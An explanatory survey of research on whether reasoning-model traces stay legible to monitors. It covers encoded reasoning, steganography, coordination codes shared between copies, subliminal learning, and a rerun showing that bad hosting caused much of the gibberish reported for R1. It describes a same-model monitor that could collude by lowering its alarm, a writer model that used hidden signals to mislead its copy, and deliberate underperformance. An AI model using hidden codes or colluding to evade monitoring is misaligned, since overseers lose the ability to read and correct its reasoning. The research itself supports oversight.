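# Who can read a model's reasoning: legibility to different readers and codes shared between copies of one model

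## Reasoning traces and the readers they are judged by

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports average trace lengths from 686 to 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words) across 12 openly available models. The model produces each token from all the text before it, so it can use a sum that it wrote down earlier in the trace.

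Developers train these models mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer (a number against an answer key, say, or code against a set of tests), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, a trace in tidy English and a trace in fragments earn the same reward if both end in the right answer. The blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, points out that success makes every token of the attempt a little more likely, including tokens that didn't help reach the answer. If the model happened to repeat a word just after a good step, training reinforces the repetition along with the step.

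A model's wording may not change even when training leaves it free to, and developers can limit any change, commonly by penalizing the model for moving too far from its state before this training. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an experiment that instead encouraged change. Experimenters trained a small model on school mathematics while making its word choice unusually random and rewarding variety. Nonsense tokens accumulated in the traces while accuracy held steady or rose. The nonsense mostly disappeared with less randomness or without the reward for variety. Even in the strangest traces, the arithmetic appeared in plain sentences between the nonsense. Training can also make traces more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines reports of such a gain early in training and finds that it depends strongly on the training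 data.

People want to read traces mainly for safety. A model that needs several steps of planning to do something harmful may have to write the plan down, and a human or AI monitor can then detect it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the example of a trace containing a plan to trick the user into handing over full control of a computer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists such monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. Developers also use traces to train smaller models, which doesn't require anyone to understand them.

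### Strange wording and hidden content

A trace can stop looking like ordinary English for several different reasons. Suppose a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes.

Linguistic drift is a gradual change in a model's wording during training that nobody, including the model, intends. An invented example is "Leaves 14:10, lantern the 95 minutes on, so 15:45", where "lantern" has replaced "carry". Compression into shorthand drops words but keeps the content, as in "14:10 +95 → 15:45 ok". The taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* treats compression as a kind of drift, along with jargon and language mixing.

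Encoded reasoning conveys its useful content through something other than the ordinary meaning of its words. For example, a model might write "Heron, heron, finch, so 15:45", where a heron stands for 45 minutes and a finch for 5. Steganography hides a message in text that looks innocent. For example, a model might write "The timetable looks fine, so 15:45", using "fine" instead of "good" to record that the passenger will miss a connection.

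Not all papers define these terms in the same way. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reserves "encoded reasoning" for information concealed in text that seems interpretable, a definition that would exclude the herons. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as synonyms.

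The classical definition of steganography is stricter than either usage, because it requires text carrying a hidden message to be statistically indistinguishable from text without one. Anwar and colleagues observe that applying this definition to traces is circular. An investigator would first need a set of traces known to hide nothing, and nobody can assemble that set without already being able to tell which traces hide something. A trace's appearance is not much help either, since hidden content can look entirely normal and odd text can be a harmless leftover of training.

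A model's habitual unusual wording, its dialect, may therefore carry meaning or none. 1a3orn lists six possible causes. The model may have found a more efficient language for its work, or training may have reinforced useless by-products. Filler may help it break out of a repetitive line of thought. It may be hiding something on purpose, its language may have drifted, or two separately learned habits may be in conflict. Several of these could act at once or follow one another during training. 1a3orn doubts that the hiding is deliberate so long as developers do not reward or punish the contents of the trace, and cites an odd word that OpenAI's o3 used relatively more often on dull science puzzles than on puzzles about alignment. Deleting the strange words could in principle help tell the causes apart, since performance should suffer if they are a working language but change little or not at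 all if they are an accidental by-product.

### What researchers have meant by "legible"

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an early and demanding sense of "legible", in which a solution is legible if a weaker model can check it. The paper studies solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and its formal definition has two conditions. Completeness requires that one model, the prover, produce correct solutions and that the weaker model, the verifier, accept them. Soundness requires that the verifier reject every incorrect solution, even from a "sneaky" prover rewarded for fooling it. Real models meet both conditions only approximately. Models trained only for correct answers were highly accurate, but people under time pressure found their solutions hard to evaluate. Training against small verifiers made solutions easier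 for both people and the verifiers to check, though with some loss of accuracy.

Emmons and colleagues changed the test from whether a reader can check a trace to whether a reader can follow it. They call a trace legible if a typical person can follow it unaided, in the language of the original question. An AI judge scores legibility from 0 to 4 in place of a person. Confused or wrong reasoning can still score 4 if a reader can follow it. The judge also scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. In their example, a complete solution in German to a question in English scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. They apply both scores only to hard problems that the model solved, because the model may not need the trace for an easy problem, and a failed attempt may be muddled simply because the problem was beyond the model's ability.

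Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) also uses an AI judge, but that judge looks for meaningless text, according to Roytburg and colleagues. This is a narrower test than whether a person can follow the reasoning. Competent German is meaningful even to a judge whose human users can't read it, and a dense proof may contain no meaningless words and still be too hard for most readers.

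Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed each of four groups of 25 participants one type of trace and asked them to rate it on a five-point scale, for instance on whether they had understood the reasoning. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scored 3.46 on that item, while summaries of the same traces scored 4.55. But when the researchers trained four smaller models on the different types, the raw traces, which participants had found tiring to read, gave the best accuracy in three of them.

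Roytburg and colleagues define a reasoning trace as legible to the extent that a weaker model, shown part of it, can go on to reach the right answer. Their definition does not require that a person be able to follow the trace.

DeepSeek-R1 appears in four of these five studies, and how legible it seems depends on how each study defines legibility. Emmons and colleagues gave it 99.2% of the maximum legibility score. Bhambri and colleagues' ratings put it last, though still above the middle of their scale, and Roytburg and colleagues ranked it third of twelve on their main measure of help to weaker models. Jose found a lot of illegible text in its traces, but *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports much less using the same code with the model hosted by another company. These results do not contradict one another, because the studies used different tasks, but they make it uninformative to say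 only that R1's traces are legible or illegible.

### One trace under five definitions

In an invented example, a model is asked in English what 40 pens cost at a shop that sells only full packs of 12, at 9 euros a pack. The model writes "Gravel gravel. 40/12 = 3.33, lantern up, vier packs. 4 × 9 = 36. Gravel." and answers 36 euros.

A weak verifier could probably check this by redoing the division and the multiplication, and it would have a fair chance of noticing if the trace had stopped at three packs and 27 euros. (Strictly, Kirchner's definition applies to a model's solutions over many problems, with an adversary trying to cheat, so a single trace can only illustrate it.) The trace would also help a weaker model. If it were cut off after "vier packs", only one multiplication would remain.

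The trace would lose marks under Emmons and colleagues' rubric for the German word, "lantern up" and "gravel", and might get 2 or 3 out of 4. Its coverage would be close to full. A judge looking for meaningless text should object at least to "gravel". People's ratings are hard to guess, and would depend a lot on whether they read German and how much "gravel" bothered them.

Suppose the model had instead written "I should think about how the shop sells its pens. Having considered the packs carefully, I am confident that the answer is 36." This is ordinary English that a person can follow easily. It would score 4 for legibility, and a search for meaningless text would find none. But the ugly trace is better for a verifier and for a weaker model, because this one gives the verifier nothing to check except the answer and gives the weaker model no help until the last word.

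Whether a trace is legible depends on who is reading it, for what purpose and with how much effort. Anwar and colleagues note that a message in French may be full of information but useless to a reader who understands only English. Using an AI judge complicates the assessment, because the judge has to estimate what some other reader could follow. When Emmons and colleagues tested their judge on traces rewritten in simple ciphers, the legibility scores fell sharply, as they should have. This result does not show whether the judge itself could have deciphered the text.

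A reader may use a reasoning trace to check an answer, notice a bad intention or find the step that decided the outcome, and a trace that serves one of these aims can fail another. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the wording of a trace indicated which steps were consequential reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

Both papers limit the reader's effort, since Kirchner's human judges had limited time and the person Emmons and colleagues imagine has no tools. With a translation program, that person could make the German trace readable in seconds. Emmons and colleagues accept this, and treat legibility to an unaided human as a lower bound on what monitors in general could get from a trace.

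Legibility is also separate from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be easy to read and still be unfaithful. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found cases where models produced coherent arguments for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked separately whether Y is bigger than X.

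A legibility score can also conceal how closely the reader is related to the writer. The main judge in Emmons and colleagues was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote some of the traces it scored. Because a model might be lenient towards its own output, they repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The legibility of the Pro traces barely changed, from 99.81% to 99.72%, while that of Qwen3 235B, a model from another company, fell from 97.33% to 93.61%. They regard the two sets of results as similar, and the drop may show only that Flash was stricter about untidy text. But both judges belong to the Gemini family. If Gemini models used wording that only they understood, replacing one Gemini judge with another would be unlikely to reveal it.

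## How copies of one model could share a code that outsiders miss

If Gemini models do have wording that only they understand, it could have arisen in three ways. In the train example, where "lantern" replaced "carry", training might have given "lantern" that private meaning, which would be stored in the weights that every copy shares. Or training might have taught no such meaning, but a second copy could still understand the word because it has the same habits and would have picked "lantern" itself. Or both copies might have read something that outsiders had not, such as a glossary in their prompt that explains the word.

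### Schelling's coordination games

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered people who want to make the same choice but cannot talk to each other first. He asked his students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York. Many of them chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. Any other time and place would work just as well if both people chose it. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

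Focal points can be fairly weak. In another of Schelling's games, two players each name heads or tails and win money only if they agree. *anchoring for coordination*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a small trial in which 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads. Although most people in both roles chose heads, randomly pairing one person from each would produce a match only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

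A focal point also depends on shared background that makes one option stand out. "Heads" comes first in the usual phrase, and people who had never heard of Grand Central could not have thought of meeting there. Copies of a language model share an enormous amount of background, but people and other models have most of it too. A code that outsiders would miss has to draw on the background that only the copies share.

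### Conventions learned in training

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied coordination without such a background. In their simplest game, two strangers each pull one of ten unmarked levers and score a point if they pull the same one. They can only choose at random, which scores 0.1 points on average. If matching on one particular lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, that lever is the only one both players can single out, so two sensible strangers pull it and score 0.9. Choosing at random among the other nine would average 0.11.

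Self-play does not find this solution. In self-play, a single training process controls both players, so it can settle on any of the levers that pay a full point and then score 1 every time. Another training run will probably settle on a different lever. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, exposes the problem. Hu and colleagues call the task zero-shot coordination because the agents meet once and have no chance to adapt to each other. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that the agents' designers may agree beforehand on a learning rule, but not on the random seeds of the training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn through self-play to avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Robots from separate runs would crash half the time.

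The effect can be very large in a game with room for signals. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and must use moves to give hints. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by a standard self-play method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one badly matched pair, the first agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint to mean that it should play its second card. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports similar habits among agents in a cooking game. They signalled by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and with an unfamiliar partner they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

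Separate training does not always lower cross-play scores this much. When Hu and colleagues also trained the Hanabi agents to predict whether a card was playable, the average cross-play score rose to 17.65. One self-play agent trained with this extra task scored 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Other-play, the method that gives the paper its name, randomly relabels the colours for each agent during training, so that a convention tied to one colour no longer helps. It raised the cross-play score to 15.32 on its own and to 22.07 with the extra task. It did not remove every private convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling does not affect this rule because it treats all colours the same.

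Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces resembles self-play in that each training update changes the writer and the reader together, because the model reads the early part of its trace while it writes the rest. If the model starts using "lantern" to mean "carry", the later steps can adjust to it, and the model still reaches the right answer. Every copy inherits the adjustment. A model from a second training run with the same starting point might keep "carry" or use some other word, and it would then be in the position of the unfamiliar Hanabi partner.

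The comparison is limited because the Hanabi agents had to invent their signals from nothing, whereas a language model starts with English, which already has a word for nearly everything it needs. A common objection to the idea of a learned code is that a model gains nothing from writing in code until it can also read it, and training is unlikely to produce both abilities at once. This is a serious problem for an elaborate hidden code, but less so for drift, because "lantern" can replace "carry" a little at a time while the sums around it keep the meaning clear. But those sums would also help an outsider work out what "lantern" means.

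### How often two copies would match

Suppose training has taught a model no convention for marking a doubtful step in its working, and it picks among three options, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A reader understands the mark only if it picks the same convention. If the writer and reader choose independently, the chance of a match is the product of their probabilities for each option, added up over all three. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) calls this the agreement rate.

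| Reader | How the reader chooses | Chance of matching the writer |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 |
| An outsider with other habits | A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| An outsider who has sampled the writer many times | Always A | 0.70 |

The copy matches the writer more than twice as often as the outsider that relies on its own habits, but less often than the outsider that has studied the writer and always chooses A. An outsider that always chooses the writer's most likely option succeeds as often as the writer picks it, and two copies that both sample can never match more often than that, whatever the probabilities. If both copies always chose their most likely option, they would always match, but the outsider that always chooses A would also always match the writer.

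Anyone who can query the model can therefore find a pure focal point. If the model picks its favourite with probability 0.7, a few dozen samples would almost certainly reveal it, provided that the investigator puts the model in the same situation as the writer. The favourite can change with the prompt, so the one found in casual conversation may not be the one the model uses in the middle of a proof.

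Copies can also coordinate through a secret key in their context. If somebody rolls a die to choose among A, B and C and writes the result into a prompt that both copies receive, the copies match every time. Anyone who hasn't seen the prompt, including another copy of the model, guesses correctly only one time in three. Querying the model doesn't help, because its habits didn't affect the choice. A key of 20 random binary digits has more than a million possible values, so a guess would almost certainly be wrong.

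But the key is secret only from people who can't see the context. A developer who keeps complete logs has the key, even if nobody has recognised it as one. A shared file or an earlier conversation could also serve as the key, even if nobody intended it as a password. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) points to preliminary work in which independent agents' ability to agree on compatible schemes seemed to depend on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. Copies that start from a blank conversation lack the first two.

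### Experiments on language models that cannot communicate

Ballestero and colleagues measured agreement rates in 16 language models in November 2025. They asked each model 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, 50 times each in separate conversations. In one version the model only had to give a valid answer. In a second it would win a reward if another language model gave the same answer, and in a third it would win if the other model gave a different one. About 300 people answered the same questions, with each person assigned to one of the three versions.

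| Pair | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies agreed with each other about 20 points more often than different models did when they had no reason to differ. But different models still matched each other more often than two people did. To show that copies share a code, a study would therefore have to find more agreement between them than the general similarity between language models can explain.

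The models did more than repeat their habits. They answered 1 only 5.8% of the time when they just had to name a number, but 78.8% of the time when they were trying to match. Even so, agreement fell slightly in three of the 16 models when they tried to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, rather than another language model, changed its written reasoning but raised agreement by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. In these simple games, then, sharing habits mattered much more than knowing they were shared.

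Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In their main comparison of seven open models, the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions when trying to coordinate, but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, people often agreed on an option with some cultural meaning, whereas the models leaned towards options that were central or conveniently placed in the list. Models from the same family matched one another more often than mixed groups did.

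More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. Aharon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then often chose the first option anyway, which could not work as a meeting point because the order was shuffled. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought their coordination up to human levels or above. The option that models converge on may therefore be one that a person reading a trace would not think of, and a sentence in the prompt can change it.

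Agreeing on a colour falls far short of passing a message. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) came closer in *For Your Eyes Only*. They gave one copy of a model two words, told it which was the target and had it write a description of each. A second copy, with no access to the first copy's context, read the descriptions and had to name the target. They ran each pair of words twice, swapping the target the second time, and counted a success only if the second copy was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

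With no restrictions, five of the seven models scored above 90% on 300 pairs, often because the writer stated which word was the target. The researchers then told the writer to hide its signal from an uninformed reader, and had another model reject descriptions with obvious giveaways. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 92% of pairs. The other six succeeded on 5% to 64%, although some of their failures came from running out of space before finishing an answer rather than from choosing a poor signal.

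Shirnin and Kudelya also had three of the models read each other's signals, using 30 pairs of words on which all three had already succeeded with their own copies. Copies therefore scored 100% by design, while readers from a different company succeeded on between 40% and 83% of the pairs. Across the full set of word pairs, gpt-oss-120b understood its own copies only 39% of the time once the giveaways had been removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an outsider, understood gpt-oss-120b's signals on 83% of the selected pairs. The experiment supports the claim that signals carry over imperfectly between models, but it doesn't measure how much of an advantage a copy has over a capable outsider.

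Both sides in that experiment also knew they were playing a signalling game. A model working on a mathematics problem hasn't been told to signal, and a copy that reads its trace may not know there is anything to look for. The results are therefore better evidence of what models can do when asked than of what their traces contain.

### Whoever holds a copy can try to decode

Artem Karpov, a researcher on steganography in language models, bases an argument about monitoring on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. A code shared between copies of a model fails that standard if it has no key, because an investigator can give the same model the same prompt and trace and ask for the hidden content, or cut the trace off after a strange symbol and ask what it means. A monitor that shares some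 weights with the writer might also be able to decode the content. Karpov argues that hidden reasoning becomes much more dangerous when the reader has a private key, or a way of decoding that the monitor does not know about.

The argument is sound for focal points, as the matching example shows. An investigator can even pose as one of the copies and ask the other to choose. The argument needs more care for a convention learned in training, because an investigator with the right weights must still get the model to produce the meaning. A model may use "lantern" correctly in the middle of a sum and be unable to explain it, much as people follow grammar rules they can't state. If asked about the word in an ordinary conversation, it may describe a lamp. Having the copy continue the calculation from where the word appears could reveal the meaning when a direct question doesn't.

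The main reply to Karpov is that a copy may be able to decode a message and still not report it. Karpov himself raises such a case, in which a monitor built on the same model as the one it watches might recognise a harmless-looking phrase as a signal and deliberately lower its alarm, while a human auditor saw nothing odd. A similar failure could happen without deliberate collusion, because the training that made a phrase normal for the writer may also have made it seem too ordinary for the monitor to mention.

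When Shirnin and Kudelya instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the writer, to use hidden signals to lead its copy to the wrong word, it succeeded on all 30 pairs. A copy can therefore give a wrong answer because a signal worked. This does not show that a reader would withhold what it had understood, since the experiment tested a writer following instructions to mislead.

Asking a copy therefore gives stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. If a copy recovers a fact that the investigator can check and that outsiders with the same information could not recover, this is good evidence that the trace contains information only the copy can read. If the copy reports nothing, the trace may be empty, the question may have been a bad one, or the copy may be withholding what it found. A measure based on what the reader can do, such as the steganographic gap, depends less on what the copy says,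 though a reader can also underperform on purpose. Access also limits the method, since the people who can run a copy of a closed model on its raw traces may all work for the company that built it.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the most striking evidence that related models can get something from text that nobody else sees. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student" on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher. When later asked for its favourite animal, it often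 says "owl".

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained, so the same data can look harmless or potent. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a teacher with a preference for cats produced 25,800 number lists. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after training on them. The figure was 87% for a student trained through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that limits each block of weights to a very simple kind of change.

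Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), building on Cloud and colleagues, explain in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher differs from the common base by a step of length *e* in some direction *t*, and training on the teacher's numbers moves the student from the base by a small step *d*. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by |*d*|² − 2*e*(*d*·*t*). If the student's step points even partly in the teacher's direction, *d*·*t* is positive, and for a small enough step the second term outweighs the first, so the student ends up closer to the teacher. Because the same direction also contains the teacher's preference for owls, the student picks up some of that as well. If the student starts from different weights, imitating the teacher's numbers need not move them in a direction that affects its preference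 for owls.

Later work suggests that transfer through numbers can occur without a common base model, which Cloud and colleagues had concluded was necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from small models that shared some parts of their history but not others. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than any of the control students, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model in the Pythia family, 97% of students did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different random starts and saw the training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of less than one point. Transfer also occurred in 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo, a differently built family.

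A common base is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference in this form of the experiment. It mattered much less, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, when Tang and colleagues trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which reveal far more than the words themselves.

Some other reports of transfer between unrelated models were explained by subtle hints in the training data. Feng and colleagues discuss a variant in which the teacher answers everyday questions instead of listing numbers, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the thing the teacher likes. The remaining answers affect models from other families, but people and AI judges can often find hints of the preference by reading them.

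Human readers and AI judges find little or no sign of the preference in the number lists. Cloud and colleagues also put the data into the prompt of the same model, without training on it, and the model did not detect the trait. This result bears most directly on reasoning traces, because the model had the right weights and could read the text, yet could not tell what training on it would have done.

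Subliminal learning is therefore not a language. Someone who knows a language can understand a sentence just by reading it, but the student learns nothing from reading the lists. It has to train on thousands of them, which changes its weights and gives it a preference rather than information it could repeat. A copy that reads a trace in a decoding test has fixed weights, so the 87% result for cats doesn't measure how much that copy would understand. The experiments do show that text can carry information about a model's weights that is unrelated to the text's meaning, and that models with similar weights are especially sensitive to it.

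Some of this information is in how often each number occurs. Anyone can count that, but an outsider couldn't tell from the counts that they have to do with dogs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies but no meaningful order, between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in the Pythia models. In OLMo only 5% to 36% survived, and in earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. The order therefore seems to matter more in some models than in others.

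Someone who holds the weights can learn more by training on a model's outputs than by reading them. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased the teacher by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. They then froze the unbiased base model's weights and trained a single new vector to make it reproduce the teacher's number lists. The new vector was very similar to the original. When they added it to the model's activity on neutral prompts and had another model summarise the responses, the summaries described the hidden bias accurately. So an investigator with the right base model and enough data could recover something that the model itself does not detect in its prompt. However, the method recovers a general leaning from thousands of examples, and nobody has shown that it could extract the plan from a single trace.

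Subliminal learning could also spread a dialect. Hatami and colleagues took a teacher model that preferred a certain animal and used its output to train students to count geometric shapes and list numbers. The models handled both images and text. The students became more likely to choose that animal's picture, by up to about 10 percentage points. Their explanations also shared more words and phrases with the teacher's than control students' explanations did, even when all of them had chosen the same picture. The training data contained none of the teacher's explanations. Hatami and colleagues did not measure whether the students understood the teacher any better. Still, a model trained on another's output may have picked up some of its habits, even if that output was only numbers, which is a reason to ask about a reader's training data before treating it as an outsider.

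## Checking that a strange trace is genuine

Before asking who can read a strange trace, an investigator has to check that the model really writes that way. The software running the model may be corrupting its output, or an AI judge may have marked down a readable trace for a reason other than legibility. Both problems affected Jose's 2025 study of illegible traces, which came up repeatedly in later discussions.

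### Jose's survey of 14 models

Jose tested 14 models on questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3 235B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and six Claude models from Anthropic. The other four, included for comparison, were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's output.

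OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility on a scale that starts at 1 for clear text. Scores in the published data go as high as 9, and Jose considered text scoring above 5 hard to monitor. Jose also split long traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters, which were scored separately. The first chunk of one R1 trace, about an organic chemistry reaction, is in ordinary English and scores 1. A later chunk, which scores 5, contains "benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", with the composer's name in the middle of "benzyne". The last chunk scores 8 and includes "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", though it still contains the model's answer, 2.

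Every reasoning model outside the Claude family produced some illegible traces but always returned to normal prose for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained both R1 and R1-Zero, almost never produced illegible traces, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. That comparison works only if the hosting companies ran all three models equally well. Traces usually started out legible and became less so. Models wrote more illegible text on harder questions, even after Jose controlled for trace length, while model size made little difference.

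Jose then tested whether QwQ was using the illegible text. He cut QwQ's traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave the legible beginning to another copy of QwQ and made it answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%. In his summary, Jose instead reports a 36% increase in wrong answers. The two figures are compatible if both are relative changes. For instance, a drop from 40% correct to 19% would roughly fit both.

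A second experiment controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question, since hard questions could produce both more gibberish and more mistakes even if neither caused the other. With 100 samples per question, the correlation between legibility and correctness averaged only 0.061. QwQ did better with legible traces on some questions and worse on others.

Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model, but no more useful than ordinary English would be. He thought it might be left over from training, with words that trigger the next step of the reasoning without expressing it. He considered a private language unlikely, because a model that had found a better medium than English should have got more questions right when using it. This is a fair argument against a code that outperforms English, but not against one that is only as good, since its use wouldn't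 correlate with accuracy either.

### What a truncation test removes

Cutting off a trace removes much more than its strange words. In the earlier train example, "Leaves 14:10, lantern the 95 minutes on, so 15:45", a cut at "lantern" also removes "so 15:45". The model would therefore lose its answer even if "lantern" meant nothing. A cut in a real trace can remove thousands of words, and Jose noted that even chunks with high scores contained some relevant words.

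Cutting a trace short also stops the model before it has finished working, which may lower accuracy on hard problems however legible the text is. To allow for this, an experimenter could cut legible traces on the same questions at the same points and compare the drops in accuracy. If accuracy falls less when a strange ending is removed than when a legible one is, the strange text was probably less useful. But this would still compare whole endings, so it couldn't identify which words mattered.

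Deleting only the suspect words would be more precise, but the model then has to continue from text it would not have written, which can itself lower accuracy a little. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* instead measures a step's importance as the change in expected reward from including that step, estimated by having the model continue the trace many times. This isolates the effect of one step and lets the model finish its work. However, a step may score highly only because of a single number in it, while the odd words around that number contribute nothing.

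### The same model on another host

R1 is too large for most researchers to run on their own machines, so many use OpenRouter, as Jose did. This service passes each request to one of several companies hosting the model. The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively through OpenRouter and had found its traces fluent even on hard questions. To him, Jose's examples looked like "token soup", a jumble of words that might almost have been drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Some hosts that had set R1 up badly sometimes produced such text, in final answers as well as in traces. The examples also looked different from the odd wording of OpenAI's o3, which repeats certain words.

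Jose replied that, as far as he remembered, the hosts with clean traces were marked as quantized, meaning they store the model's weights at lower precision to save money. When he left those hosts out, he consistently found illegible traces. He added that a lower temperature, which makes the model's word choice less random, also reduced the illegible text.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same judge and the same 100 questions, taking three samples of each. Jose's requests all went to a host called Targon, which no longer offered R1, so the rerun used another called Novita. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts had reduced the weights to the same 8-bit precision. He first let some requests go to a third host, Azure, but dropped it because the model there often seemed to run out of space before answering.

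| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 60 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored 5. In those three, the judge mostly flagged repetition, awkward phrasing and chemical notation that a non-specialist might not follow. None of the three traces contained anything like the Sibelius passage.

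The accuracy figures matter because Novita could have been the faulty host, serving a damaged model that happened to write clearly. With only about 300 traces from each host, the difference in fully correct answers is small enough to be chance. The difference in wrong answers, 11.5 percentage points, is much harder to explain by chance, and R1 did no better at science on Targon than on Novita.

Of the 60 most illegible traces from Targon, 42 led to wrong answers. Hard questions might cause both gibberish and mistakes, so nostalgebraist looked at how Novita did on the same questions. On questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. These questions were harder than average, since Novita's error rate on all the questions was 28.8%, but difficulty can't account for the gap between the two hosts. Part of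 that gap may come from picking out the questions on which Targon happened to do worst, though probably not all 30 points.

The rerun did not show what was wrong with Targon's setup, and DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare with. Still, the simplest explanation is that a fault on the host's side produced most of the gibberish in Jose's R1 traces. Such a fault could also explain why the traces got worse as they went on, because a model has to continue from any wrong word it has written.

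Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results, so the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested the model's abilities on different hosts instead of trusting OpenRouter's labels, and that the work should have been "a mildly interesting blogpost about a subset of the results".

He still thinks the truncation and resampling experiments show that models get some use out of illegible text. He also thinks the results for the Qwen models may depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of this. He pointed out that illegible reasoning might be better for a model than no reasoning but worse than clear reasoning. If a model can use a text better than a monitor can, that is a concern even when the text is inefficient. On this point nostalgebraist largely agreed. He had meant only that R1 did no better with the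 gibberish than it could have in clear language. He suspected that the gibberish was no better than stopping early either, but had not tested this.

### What the judge was scoring

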